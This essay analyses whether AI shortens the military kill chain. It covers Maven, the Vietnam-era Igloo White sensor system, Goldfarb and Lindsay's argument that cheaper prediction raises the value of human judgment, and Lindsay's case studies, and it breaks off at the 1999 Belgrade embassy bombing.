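# Does AI Compress the Kill Chain? Prediction, Judgment and Friction in Military Targeting

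## What is the kill chain, and what would it mean to compress it?

The kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, strikes it and checks the result. The U.S. Air Force version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To compress the chain is to shorten it, and many officers, software companies and commentators now say that artificial intelligence (AI) does this. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubt that it is that simple. They argue that AI makes prediction (filling in missing information from available data) easier, but that people must still judge what outcomes are worth. Whether they are right depends partly on which steps take the most time, and on what gets shorter.

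### Six steps and a loop

The Air Force wording dates from October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then Chief of Staff, predicted that by 2025 armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* now gives the six steps as the procedure for targets found too late to include in the day's plan. Targets that planners know about in advance go through a slower cycle, which typically takes 72 to 96 hours.

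Suppose an enemy truck with a missile launcher is hiding near a road. In the find step, a drone watching an area that commanders have picked detects a vehicle-sized source of heat. To fix the target, staff point other sensors at it, confirm that it is a launcher and not a fuel tanker, and get coordinates precise enough for a weapon. The truck then drives off, so someone has to track it. If it vanishes behind a ridge, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again. In the target step, staff decide what effect they want, choose an aircraft and a munition, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (orders that say when and against whom force may be used), estimate the harm to nearby civilians, and obtain approval. In the engage step, they send the order to the pilot, who attacks. Finally, they assess the strike, using new images to judge whether the launcher is destroyed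 or needs to be hit again.

The U.S. Air Force notes that the target step can be the longest of the six because it has so many requirements. Some of the steps can also overlap. An armed drone can find and fix a target almost simultaneously, and staff can work on the approval while others are still tracking. Clear guidance beforehand and people working in parallel can therefore compress the chain somewhat without AI.

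Officers often describe the same activity as a loop of four parts: observe, orient, decide, act. John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed it in briefings from the 1970s on. Finding is observing. Fixing and tracking combine more observation with orientation, which for Boyd meant making sense of a situation in light of experience. The target step is deciding, engaging is acting, and assessing is observing again, which closes the loop. The match is imperfect because a kill chain follows a single target, while Boyd's loop describes a contest in which each opponent tries to act before the other understands what has changed. A force can therefore complete many kill chains quickly and still misunderstand the war it is fighting.

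Neither diagram shows what can go wrong. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used the term "friction" for the errors, accidents and uncertainties that make war go differently from the plan. For example, clouds may cover the road, two databases may give different coordinates, or a pilot may mishear an order. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay opposed to compression, draws on Clausewitz to argue that commanders learn to read bad information by spending time with it. On this view, a faster process doesn't reduce friction but stops people from noticing it. The U.S. Air Force is less pessimistic, but acknowledges that a shorter decision cycle leaves less time to coordinate, which raises the risk of friendly fire, civilian deaths, duplicate attacks and ill-suited weapons. Commanders have to weigh these dangers against the risk that the target gets away.

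### Software that advises, weapons that fire

Lindsay, in an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished, separates automated weapons from decision support systems. An automated weapon can, to some degree, select or engage targets by itself. Naval mines did this in the nineteenth century, and the Patriot air defence system has long had a fully automatic mode. A decision support system gives people intelligence, options or rankings but does not fire anything. Much of the public argument about military AI concerns killer robots, but nearly all the software at issue in the debate on compression is decision support.

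David Deptula, the retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, made a similar distinction when he spoke to Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. He was concerned with whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it, and whether commanders keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. This describes the software clearly enough, but it doesn't establish how much the person at the screen really decides, which depends partly on how much time that person has.

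### The case for a shorter chain

The oldest argument for speed is that the side that sees, decides and acts faster holds the initiative, because its opponent is left responding to situations that have already passed. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel and his deputy, Robert Work, made this the core of their Third Offset Strategy. Artificial Bureaucracy explains that an "offset" is a bet that a technological lead can make up for a weakness a country cannot fix directly. Nuclear weapons had offset the Soviet Union's larger army in the 1950s, and precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft did so from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons of their own. Work looked less to a new weapon than to new ways of organising operations, which were meant to let U.S. forces decide faster than either rival and keep both off balance. Speed also matters against a single target, because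 a launcher that will move in ten minutes is safe from a kill chain that takes an hour.

A second argument starts from the volume of data. Joseph Votel, who led U.S. Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) covers a keynote that year by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's response to the data problem, and reports the conclusion that adding even 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible.

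Moving data between systems also took time. Sensors and databases came from different makers in different formats, and people transferred information between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was founding director of the Pentagon's project, told an interviewer that analysts had spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had moved detections between eight or nine systems, work that one system now does. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) summarises an interview in which Shyam Sankar, of the software supplier Palantir, likewise complained that targeting is "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process".

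These points answer the worry about friction better than the people who raise it usually admit. If Cukor's proportions are even roughly right, most of the time in the old chain went on fetching and copying rather than deliberation. Software that removes the fetching could shorten the chain and still give analysts more time to think.

### Maven, from video to strike

On 26 April 2017, Work signed the memo that founded Project Maven, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2017). In it he wrote that the department had taken only tentative steps with AI and had to move much faster. The team's first task, Breaking Defense (2017) reported, was to build software that sorted the video from surveillance drones. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the team initially concentrated on 38 classes of object, chosen for the fight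 against the Islamic State. It began with six members, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that its tools were soon used in that fight. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests by its employees. Palantir took its place and built the Maven Smart System, now the U.S. military's main AI-assisted targeting and command software, which U.S. forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

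Public demonstrations show fairly well what a user sees. CSIS and Artificial Bureaucracy, working from these and from other material, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The software gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and other feeds and lays them over one map. The version at U.S. Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, put a yellow box around a possible target. A person reviews the label.
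3. Three clicks turn the mark into a formal detection and place it in a queue. The queue looks like an office project board, with a column for each stage and the targets moving from left to right.
4. The software proposes aircraft or other means of attack and ranks them. The user can compare time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. An officer picks an option. Depending on who is using the system, the package goes to a superior for approval or moves on to execution, and the user watches the result through the same sensor feeds.

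Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were a late addition to this system. They summarise documents and answer questions in ordinary English. They do not detect vehicles in images, though a former Maven technologist quoted by CSIS says they can find patterns among thousands of detections.

The yellow boxes speed up the find and fix steps, and the ranked list takes over some of the paperwork in the target step. Neither feature covers legal review, the estimate of civilian harm or the approval. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without reducing rigour or the quality of judgment, but its evidence covers volume and staffing, not the quality of decisions.

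### Four things that "compression" can mean

"Compression" can refer to changes in four different quantities. *Time per target* runs from first detection to the strike, and it matters when the target is a launcher on the road. *Targets per day* measures the whole organisation's output, which can rise without any target taking less time if more people or machines work in parallel. *Staff per target* falls when fewer people do the same work, and the best-known claim for Maven, from U.S. Army exercises, is about this quantity. *Time to the result* is how long it takes to achieve the war's aim, whether that is a surrender, a ceasefire or an open shipping lane.

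The last cannot be calculated from the first three. The U.S. Air Force warns that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", with no strategy to guide them. The first three can also conflict with one another, as a hypothetical example shows.

Imagine a chain that takes 60 minutes: 40 to find and identify a target, 20 to review and authorise the strike. Software then makes the first part 20 times faster. The 40 minutes shrink to 2, and the total falls to 22. That is a large gain, but the chain as a whole is only about 2.7 times faster. In general, if finding takes *a* minutes, review takes *b*, and software speeds up the finding by a factor *s*, then

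total time = *a*/*s* + *b*.

The total never drops below *b*, however large *s* becomes. Here *b* is 20 minutes, so speeding up finding cannot make the chain more than three times faster than it was.

If the faster software delivers 60 candidates an hour and a full review of each takes 20 minutes, every hour brings 1,200 minutes of work, enough to occupy 20 reviewers without a break. A single reviewer could keep up only by spending one minute on each candidate. A reviewer who takes the full 20 minutes will finish three cases in the first hour and leave 57 waiting. The last of those will not be finished for another 19 hours, and the launcher will have long since moved. Better detection will then have increased the time per target for most of the queue.

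A defender of compression can fairly reply that much of the 20-minute review may be clerical. Perhaps 15 of those minutes are spent copying coordinates and calling around for an aircraft with enough fuel. If software does that part as well, the chain takes 7 minutes and the same flow needs 5 reviewers, each of whom still spends 5 minutes on the substance of every case. So a good deal depends on how much of the review is clerical and how much is judgment.

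### Igloo White

The U.S. military built a partly automated chain half a century before Maven. By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam and took up a proposal from university scientists for a barrier of sensors. The part that survived, Igloo White, monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the web of jungle roads in Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South.

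*Igloo White* (2004), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the system worked. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 battery-powered sensors in strings of five or six. Acoustic sensors picked up engines and voices, and seismic sensors detected ground tremors. Other aircraft circled and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched them to maps of the trail. Analysts used the sequence of signals to work out a convoy's speed and direction and predict where it would be next. In some cases, strike aircraft could be there in five minutes. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's own history, quotes a general who inspected the centre during the 1970–71 dry season and found that it was locating traffic with a delay of less than five minutes.

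Igloo White, then, did well on time per target, but its weakness was detection. Wind, thunder and frogs set off the sensors. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the chemical sensors, and Nalty lists recordings of truck noise as another possible trick. Entire routes had no sensors because the Americans did not know about them.

Assessment was weaker still. Seventh Air Force, which ran the strikes, claimed 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1970–71 season. Analysts at the sensor centre estimated that only about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. New trucks kept arriving, so that comparison is inconclusive, but a CIA memo from the following winter casts more doubt on the claims. *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) reports that the Air Force claimed nearly 18,000 trucks destroyed and 7,000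 damaged in 1971, when North Vietnam's whole stock was between 18,000 and 23,000. The CIA counted only 75 percent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 percent of those reported damaged, which still left 15,200 losses for the year. Yet the provisional figure for 1971 imports was 4,000 trucks, and the stock was about double its level early in the war.

In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that the Air Force had claimed far more trucks over the past year than the U.S. embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. (Artificial Bureaucracy wrongly credits this remark to the CIA.) General William Momyer, a former commander of Seventh Air Force, later said that claims had at times been twice the total truck inventory. The claims can be partly defended, because the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, whom Air & Space Forces Magazine cites, found that they roughly matched the number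 of trucks North Vietnam imported. The CIA also allowed that its import figures might be too low.

The totals also cover the whole air campaign, including gunships that mostly found their own targets, so they do not measure what the sensors achieved. Crews in Commando Bolt used sensor data to bomb convoys at night, but Major General Alton Slay, Seventh Air Force's deputy chief of staff for operations, doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" that way.

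In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South, using some tanks that had come down the Ho Chi Minh Trail undetected. Nalty concludes that bombing the trail made the war harder for Hanoi and may have altered the timing of its operations, but did not take the initiative away from it. North Vietnam could still wait to fight until it had the supplies.

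## Why might cheaper prediction make human judgment matter more?

Igloo White's computers could predict a convoy's position within minutes, but Seventh Air Force could not learn from those predictions how much destroying another truck would help the war effort. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) uses gaps like this to argue that cheaper prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and that both are scarce in war. If this is right, an armed force that buys better software will depend more on its people.

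### The argument, premise by premise

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier essay for the Brookings Institution, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into four components: data, prediction, judgment and action. These correspond to the stages of Boyd's loop, with prediction as orienting and judgment as deciding. Prediction here can be about the past, as when software labels a vehicle in yesterday's photograph. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) illustrates judgment with a weather forecast. The forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they dislike carrying one.

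The next premise is that recent AI has made prediction easier, but little else. Goldfarb and Lindsay applied this to image recognition, translation and victories over human champions at Go, and Lindsay later extended it to chatbots and image generators.

Butter is a complement of bread, so when bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. Similarly, when prediction gets cheaper, an organisation can make many more predictions, so it needs more data and has to decide more often what to do about them.

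The last premise is that combat data are patchy and the enemy falsifies some of them, while services, allies and political parties disagree about what they are fighting for and what they may do to get it. The article's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022), therefore predicts "organizational friction, and chronic controversy" instead of the rapid robotic wars that others expect. It also predicts that armed forces that adopt AI will become more complex.

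Goldfarb and Lindsay support this claim with two historical precedents. Industrial machinery automated movement and firepower, and digital networks later automated much of data collection. Each time, human work shifted to other tasks. Guided weapons, for instance, let smaller forces do the job, but those forces needed larger headquarters and better-educated staff. Two precedents are weak evidence about AI, particularly because the earlier machines, unlike AI, left interpretation to people.

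### A safe action, a risky action and the cost of thinking

The economic theory comes from Goldfarb's work with Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, two colleagues at the University of Toronto. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models a decision-maker choosing between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always yields *S*. The risky one yields either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less, depending on which of two states the world is in. The decision-maker has to work out what the risky action yields in each state, which takes time, whereas a standard model would assume they already know. Prediction reveals the state, and judgment reveals what the risky action is worth in it.

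An invented example shows how prediction and judgment interact. Suppose the safe action pays *S* = 6, and the risky action pays either *R* = 10 or *r* = 0. The two states are equally likely, and in each state the risky action is equally likely to pay 10 or 0. Without prediction or judgment, the decision-maker expects 5 from the risky action and so takes the safe 6. Perfect prediction alone doesn't change that choice, because someone who knows the state but not the payoff still expects 5. With both prediction and judgment, the decision-maker takes the risky action when it pays 10 and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 8.

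Slow judgment eats into that 8. The model multiplies the payoff by a factor that can be called *q*, the quality of judgment:

*q* = *λ* / (1 − (1 − *λ*)*δ*).

*λ* is the chance of working out the payoff in any one period, and *δ* is the share of its value that a payoff keeps after a one-period delay. If judgment is instant, *q* equals 1.

| Quality of judgment (*q*) | Best result without prediction | Best result with prediction | Gain from prediction |
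|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

At 0.7, judging takes so long that the decision-maker prefers the safe action, and prediction has no value. Between 0.75 and about 0.94, better judgment makes prediction more valuable, so the two are complements. Above that they become substitutes, because a person who thinks fast enough can work out the payoffs in both states beforehand and has less need to know which state will occur.

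The model therefore supports only a narrower version of the claim that cheaper prediction makes human judgment matter more in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay stress how hard judgment is in combat. But where judgment is hardest, people in the model stop judging and use a default, such as a standing order to hold fire, and better prediction doesn't help them.

### Ninety-five percent sure of a launcher

Consider again the vehicle hiding near a road, with another set of invented numbers. Software gives a probability *p* that it is a missile launcher. A correct strike is worth 10, a wrong one costs *L*, and holding fire is worth 0. The expected value of striking is 10*p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if

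*p* > *L* / (10 + *L*).

If a mistake would waste a missile on a decoy, *L* might be 10, and the commander should fire when *p* is above 0.5. If the vehicle might be a farmer's truck, *L* might be 90 and the threshold 0.9. If it might be a crowded bus, *L* might be 990 and the threshold 0.99. At *p* = 0.95, the commander should fire in the first two cases and hold fire in the third. The prediction does not supply *L*. A better camera could help show whether the alternative to a launcher is a decoy or a bus, but it could not measure how bad killing the passengers would be compared with the benefit of destroying a launcher.

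Better prediction can also make *L* matter where it didn't before. At *p* = 0.3, commanders with any of these three values hold fire, so their differences don't affect the decision. At 0.95 they disagree about whether to fire. At 0.999 they all fire, so near-perfect prediction would make their differences irrelevant again. The only remaining question would be whether the launcher is worth 10, which it might not be on the eve of a ceasefire, for example.

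Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that prediction allows riskier decisions and could make outcomes more variable. In the launcher example, suppose *L* is 90 and the old software rates each of 100 vehicles at 0.8, so the commander strikes none of them. New software rates 80 of the same vehicles at 0.95 and 20 at 0.2. The commander now strikes the 80, destroying 76 launchers and 4 other vehicles. By the commander's own values that is a gain of 400, but there are now four wrong strikes where before there were none.

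A commander can also fix *L* in advance. An order to fire whenever the prediction exceeds 0.9 in a given stretch of desert lets software apply one judgment thousands of times. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that judgment made in advance permits automation, and they expect it to concentrate decisions at the top. In a town where *L* changes from street to street, someone has to judge each prediction as it arrives. That work tends to fall to junior people, who need to understand both the local politics and the software.

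### Where the kill chain picture fits

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data they offer and how hard the judgment is. This is the 2020 version of their table:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

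The idea that software can simply speed up the chain fits logistics and administration best. Georgia Tech describes a civilian example from the 2022 article, the mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks. The trucks have plenty of maps and traffic data, and rarely need a person unless something blocks the road. Military supply is less orderly, but its aims are usually clear and it has close civilian equivalents. People still have to fit the software to the work. During the Iran war, technical experts embedded with U.S. Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps alongside its operators, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026).

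Missile defence fits only in part. An automatic mode makes sense for a system like Patriot because few people would dispute that a crew should shoot down an incoming warhead, and the crew has only seconds or minutes to do it. The difficulty is the data. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas objected that programmers would have to guess what enemy warheads and decoys looked like, could never test the system realistically, and could not repair it during a war that might last 30 to 90 minutes. In the terms of the table, the shield had a defined judgment but sparse data, a combination that makes automation risky.

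Lindsay also tests war against eight conditions for successful automation, which he takes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell:

1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
2. Large sets of examples exist, or someone can create them.
3. Goals are clear, and feedback shows whether the system has met them.
4. The task requires no long reasoning from background knowledge or common sense.
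5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
6. Some error is tolerable.
7. Whatever the software learns does not change quickly.
8. The task requires no special dexterity or mobility.

He finds that war meets almost none of them. Tolerance for error looks like an exception, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss, but they accept far less error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. The seventh condition is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will speed up war, because a faster war also changes faster, which undermines the software's training.

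Part of this list is out of date. The language models of 2026 routinely reason through long problems and can explain their answers in prose, although these explanations don't make anyone accountable for the result. The conditions requiring clear goals and stable circumstances have held up better, and command and strategy meet neither. A government deciding whether to widen a war has few comparable cases to learn from and no agreed measure of success, and it may not have a fixed sequence of steps that AI could shorten.

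Targeting tasks fall into several cells of the table. Recognising a common launcher in clear imagery is almost as routine as logistics. Identifying an unfamiliar vehicle under a net is harder because data are sparse, and approving a strike in a crowded town requires a hard judgment however good the imagery is. AI may therefore shorten the find step for each target without speeding up approval, as in the 60-minute example.

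### Can software learn judgment?

One objection is that much of what Goldfarb and his colleagues call judgment is prediction that nobody had automated yet. Agrawal and colleagues assume in a footnote that only humans can judge, and they wrote in 2019 that, outside simple experiments, an AI had no way to work out what a person values. But the launcher example suggests that software could infer this from a person's choices. Suppose a commander fired when the software gave 0.92 and held fire at 0.88 in otherwise similar cases. By the formula, the first choice implies that *L* was below 115 and the second that it was above 73. Given enough choices, software could estimate *L* closely and forecast what the commander would do next, which is prediction by the definition that Goldfarb and his colleagues use.

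Wladawsky-Berger (2020) quotes the computer scientist David Parkes, who argued that it is "decisions, not predictions, that have consequences" and anticipated machines that make decisions. When Lindsay spoke to Georgia Tech about the 2022 article, he asked when people would automate judgment and whether parts of it would be hard to automate.

In the economic theory, better prediction may or may not increase the need for human judgment. Suppose software can recognise *m* of the situations that may arise, and people have already programmed the right response to *k* of those. Humans judge the remaining *m* − *k*, while unrecognised situations get a default response that a machine can also carry out. Better prediction raises *m*, which gives people more to judge. But as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, more human judgment also gives programmers more to study, and this may raise *k*. People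 end up with more work only if *m* grows faster than *k*.

The U.S. Air Force has measured some of this in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, in April 2025, as a two-week event in Las Vegas where software developers built small decision tools alongside experienced operators. The second, that summer, was about matching weapons to targets. Henley's (2025) *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that the software took less than ten seconds per recommendation and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* reports that two companies delivered over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, about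 as accurately as humans. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is more cautious because some of the output was false.

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 plans in the time available, so the software has to rank them, and any ranking gives weights to factors such as risk, fuel and time. Someone has to choose those weights or accept the ones a programmer chose.

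The third sprint, in September 2025, is harder to reconcile with Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. This time the tools wrote whole courses of action, covering the mix of forces, routes, fuel, timing and risk. Wright-Patterson AFB's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and only 48 percent of their options were viable, while the software took under a minute and the best tools reached 97 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not usually cover such a scenario. Even so, the gap is very wide, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a later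 battle-management experiment too.

The 2020 table lists planning as a task that requires difficult judgment, but the third sprint suggests that much of planning never did. For example, evaluators can check whether a plan leaves an aircraft enough fuel to get home, because that question has a right answer. A viability score does not measure whether the mission is worth flying, which is a matter of judgment.

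Some recent writers nevertheless think the boundary between prediction and judgment is moving. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", which ideally frees people for larger questions such as compliance with the law of war. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning but maintains that nobody can rely on it for judgment. But most of the obstacles he lists concern data, such as corrupted files, classification barriers and spoofing by an adversary's AI, and do not rule out software that learns values from past choices.

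A better reply starts with who makes the judgments behind an AI system and when, a question Goldfarb and Lindsay leave open for every such system. Someone must still decide whose choices the software should imitate. If one commander acts as though *L* were 10 and another as though it were 990, software trained on both might settle on the average, 500. It would then recommend firing above a probability of 0.98, a policy neither commander held. Choosing one commander's record over the other's is itself a judgment, and where force is concerned it belongs to whoever has the authority to issue rules of engagement. Past choices also include mistakes and come from wars with other aims.

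AI cannot infer authority from data either, so even a perfect forecast of what a general would order does not have the force of an order. Lindsay points out that commanders press their subordinates to justify decisions, and that a controversial decision may lead to a court martial.

This reply is a stronger argument that humans will keep authority than that they will keep doing the work. A government could decide once whose values the software should copy, and then let it rank every target accordingly. Human judgment would matter enormously in that decision, but hardly anyone would exercise it afterwards. Goldfarb and Lindsay instead expect judgment to spread down the ranks, because they doubt that anyone can specify in advance what will matter in a war.

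## What happens when military organisations get faster information systems?

Lindsay studied military computers long before he wrote about AI, partly while serving as a U.S. Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war of 1999 and again in Iraq in 2007 and 2008. His book *Information Technology and Military Power* (Lindsay 2020) is about information practice, his term for how people in a military organisation actually use their information systems. He argues that better systems help when an organisation's way of working fits the problem it faces, a fit that an enemy has good reason to disrupt.

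### Four kinds of information practice

Lindsay calls a problem constrained if it is well structured and changes little, and unconstrained if it is ambiguous and keeps shifting. An organisation's solution is institutionalised if everyone follows the same formal procedures, and organic if people on the spot experiment and adjust. This gives four combinations:

| | Institutionalised solution | Organic solution |
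|---|---|---|
| **Constrained problem** | Managed practice (good fit) | Problematic practice (poor fit) |
| **Unconstrained problem** | Insulated practice (poor fit) | Adaptive practice (good fit) |

When the fit is poor, what staff see on their screens increasingly differs from what is happening on the ground. Lindsay calls the cause "information friction", extending Clausewitz's term "friction".

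In *Roundtable XII-9* (Grauer, Biddle and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of the book with a reply by Lindsay, the political scientist Stephen Biddle explains how one combination tends to lead to the next. In an invented example, an enemy parks its missile launchers in the open at known sites. A headquarters with standard checklists and a shared database finds them quickly, which is managed practice. The enemy then moves the launchers into farm sheds and leaves decoys at the old sites. If the staff keep using the same checklists, the result is insulated practice, with target folders that look as neat as before but describe the wrong objects.

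After some serious failures, units start to improvise, and this adaptive practice improves their intelligence. One unit questions local farmers, for example, and another writes its own software to compare images. The enemy in turn settles on whatever hides its launchers best, perhaps moving them only at night along three back roads. The problem is now constrained again, but every unit has its own software and map symbols, and further improvisation becomes problematic practice, doing as much harm as good. Headquarters eventually standardises the methods that work, and the cycle starts again.

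Goldfarb and Lindsay apply similar reasoning to AI. An enemy facing software that predicts well will try to change the problem, for example by feeding the software false data or by fighting where it is harder to judge what to do. Because the software was trained on the enemy's earlier behaviour, it may then make more mistakes while processing each target as fast as before. Someone who thinks AI compresses the kill chain can reply that engineers may retrain a model in days, whereas a headquarters might need months to rewrite its procedures. That is a real advantage, but it depends on someone noticing that the old model no longer fits, which requires checking what the strikes actually hit.

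### Radar and observers in 1940

Lindsay's example of managed practice is the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain. Its task was dangerous but fairly stable, because German aircraft had to cross the sea to reach their targets and Fighter Command had to stop them winning control of the air. Coastal radar detected aircraft as they approached, and observers at about 1,000 posts followed them by eye once they were over land. The computer scientist Susan Landau highlights the number of posts in Grossman's *Book Review*, a second set of reviews of the book.

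The radar stations telephoned their reports to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Staff there compared the reports, removed duplicates and passed a single track for each raid to the operations rooms, where controllers sent up fighters and guided them by radio. The British also intercepted German signals. Without such a system, Fighter Command would have had to keep many more aircraft on patrol, using up fuel and tiring the pilots. The system used strict central procedures to shorten the time from detecting a raid to meeting it, and these suited a problem that changed little from day to day.

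Lindsay classifies the German bombing campaign as an unconstrained problem. The Luftwaffe had to work out what to destroy in order to defeat a whole country, and it could not have learned this from more accurate reports of British aircraft.

He does not claim that information alone won the battle. In a passage that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider quotes in *Book Review*, he notes that many raids got through and that the British still needed "a mass of fighters". Audrey Kurth Cronin, a specialist in terrorism and technology who reviewed the book for Grauer and colleagues, finds the case out of place among studies of American targeting. She thinks the outcome depended as much on psychology and politics as on technology.

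Lindsay had already compared the Battle of Britain with the war in Iraq in his doctoral thesis, *Information friction* (Lindsay 2011). He concluded that forces with sophisticated computers can suffer severe information friction while others perform impressively with far simpler networks. The comparison is good evidence that better technology does not guarantee better performance, but weaker evidence that organisation makes the difference, because an air battle over southern England and an insurgency in Iraq differ in almost every other way too.

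### Raids in Anbar

In 2007 and 2008 Lindsay worked with a Navy SEAL team in a special operations task force in Anbar province, western Iraq. The insurgents lived among civilians, and tribal loyalties could shift. Despite this, the task force strongly preferred one solution, raiding houses to capture or kill particular people. Lindsay classifies this as insulated practice.

The task force's version of the kill chain was find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse. "Exploit" means collecting what a raid yields, such as phones, papers and prisoners' answers, and "analyse" means interpreting it. According to Cronin's review, Lindsay found that the task force rarely took these last two steps.

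The information that went into the raids was also poor. Analysts rotated every six months, and few spoke Arabic. Most relied on translation machines or Iraqi interpreters who might have had their own agendas. Reports misspelled names or left out a person's tribe, and the computer files were so disorderly that staff needed paper copies. Analysts used this material to draw network charts so tangled that Lindsay compares them to hairballs. The charts looked technically impressive, which made it easy to forget how doubtful the names on them were.

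Each target had an intelligence package, usually a PowerPoint slide backed by a growing folder. Artificial Bureaucracy, drawing on Lindsay's book and an earlier article of his, explains why the folders were hard to challenge. Staff had many tools for adding to a folder but few for checking its quality. The more effort they had spent on a target, the less inclined they were to ask whether the man was really an insurgent or might even become an ally. Commanders watched raids live on video, but they had no comparable feed to show them weeks later whether the SEALs had taken the right person. Lindsay writes that questions about performance were difficult to answer, "and the asking was not encouraged".

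Marines in the same province worked more like police. They moved among the population and collected information by a slower method that let them find and correct mistakes as they went. Lindsay credits them with improving control of the province. Because both forces operated there at the same time, this is the closest thing in the book to a controlled comparison.

In *Book Review*, Derek Reveron of the U.S. Naval War College questions the comparison. He asks whether the task force failed or was doing its part while others handled policing, aid and politics. If it was doing its part, the fault may lie in the strategy that assigned the raids. Reveron wanted a full chapter on conventional forces in Anbar and studies of British or Australian units working alongside the Americans. He also asks why the Marines, who prize combat too, overcame that preference when the SEALs did not.

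Lindsay's position may also have influenced his account. In his reply to the reviewers, he notes that he was a subordinate staff officer responsible for "indirect action" in a unit that admired raiders, and he was surprised that no one asked whether this had made him pessimistic. Biddle, who had spent time in headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan, wrote that everything Lindsay said about the task force rang true and that the theory explained what Biddle had seen elsewhere. This support is useful, but it is one observer's memory of other units.

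The Navy tried to fix some of the problems. Reveron helped set up a reserve programme that adopted recommendations from Lindsay's field reports. It recruited technically gifted people and trained them to work with special operations forces. The programme took many years and never fully met its goals, partly because the skills units needed changed so quickly.

The book's other two cases are the American drone campaigns after 2001 and FalconView, flight-planning software that grew out of work by Air National Guard pilots and Georgia Tech programmers.

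### The wrong building in Belgrade

The book opens during the Kosovo war, in a converted storage closet where Lindsay's intelligence division used Microsoft programs to identify Serbian targets. The war's worst targeting error came in May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Artificial Bureaucracy retells Lindsay's account of how it happened.

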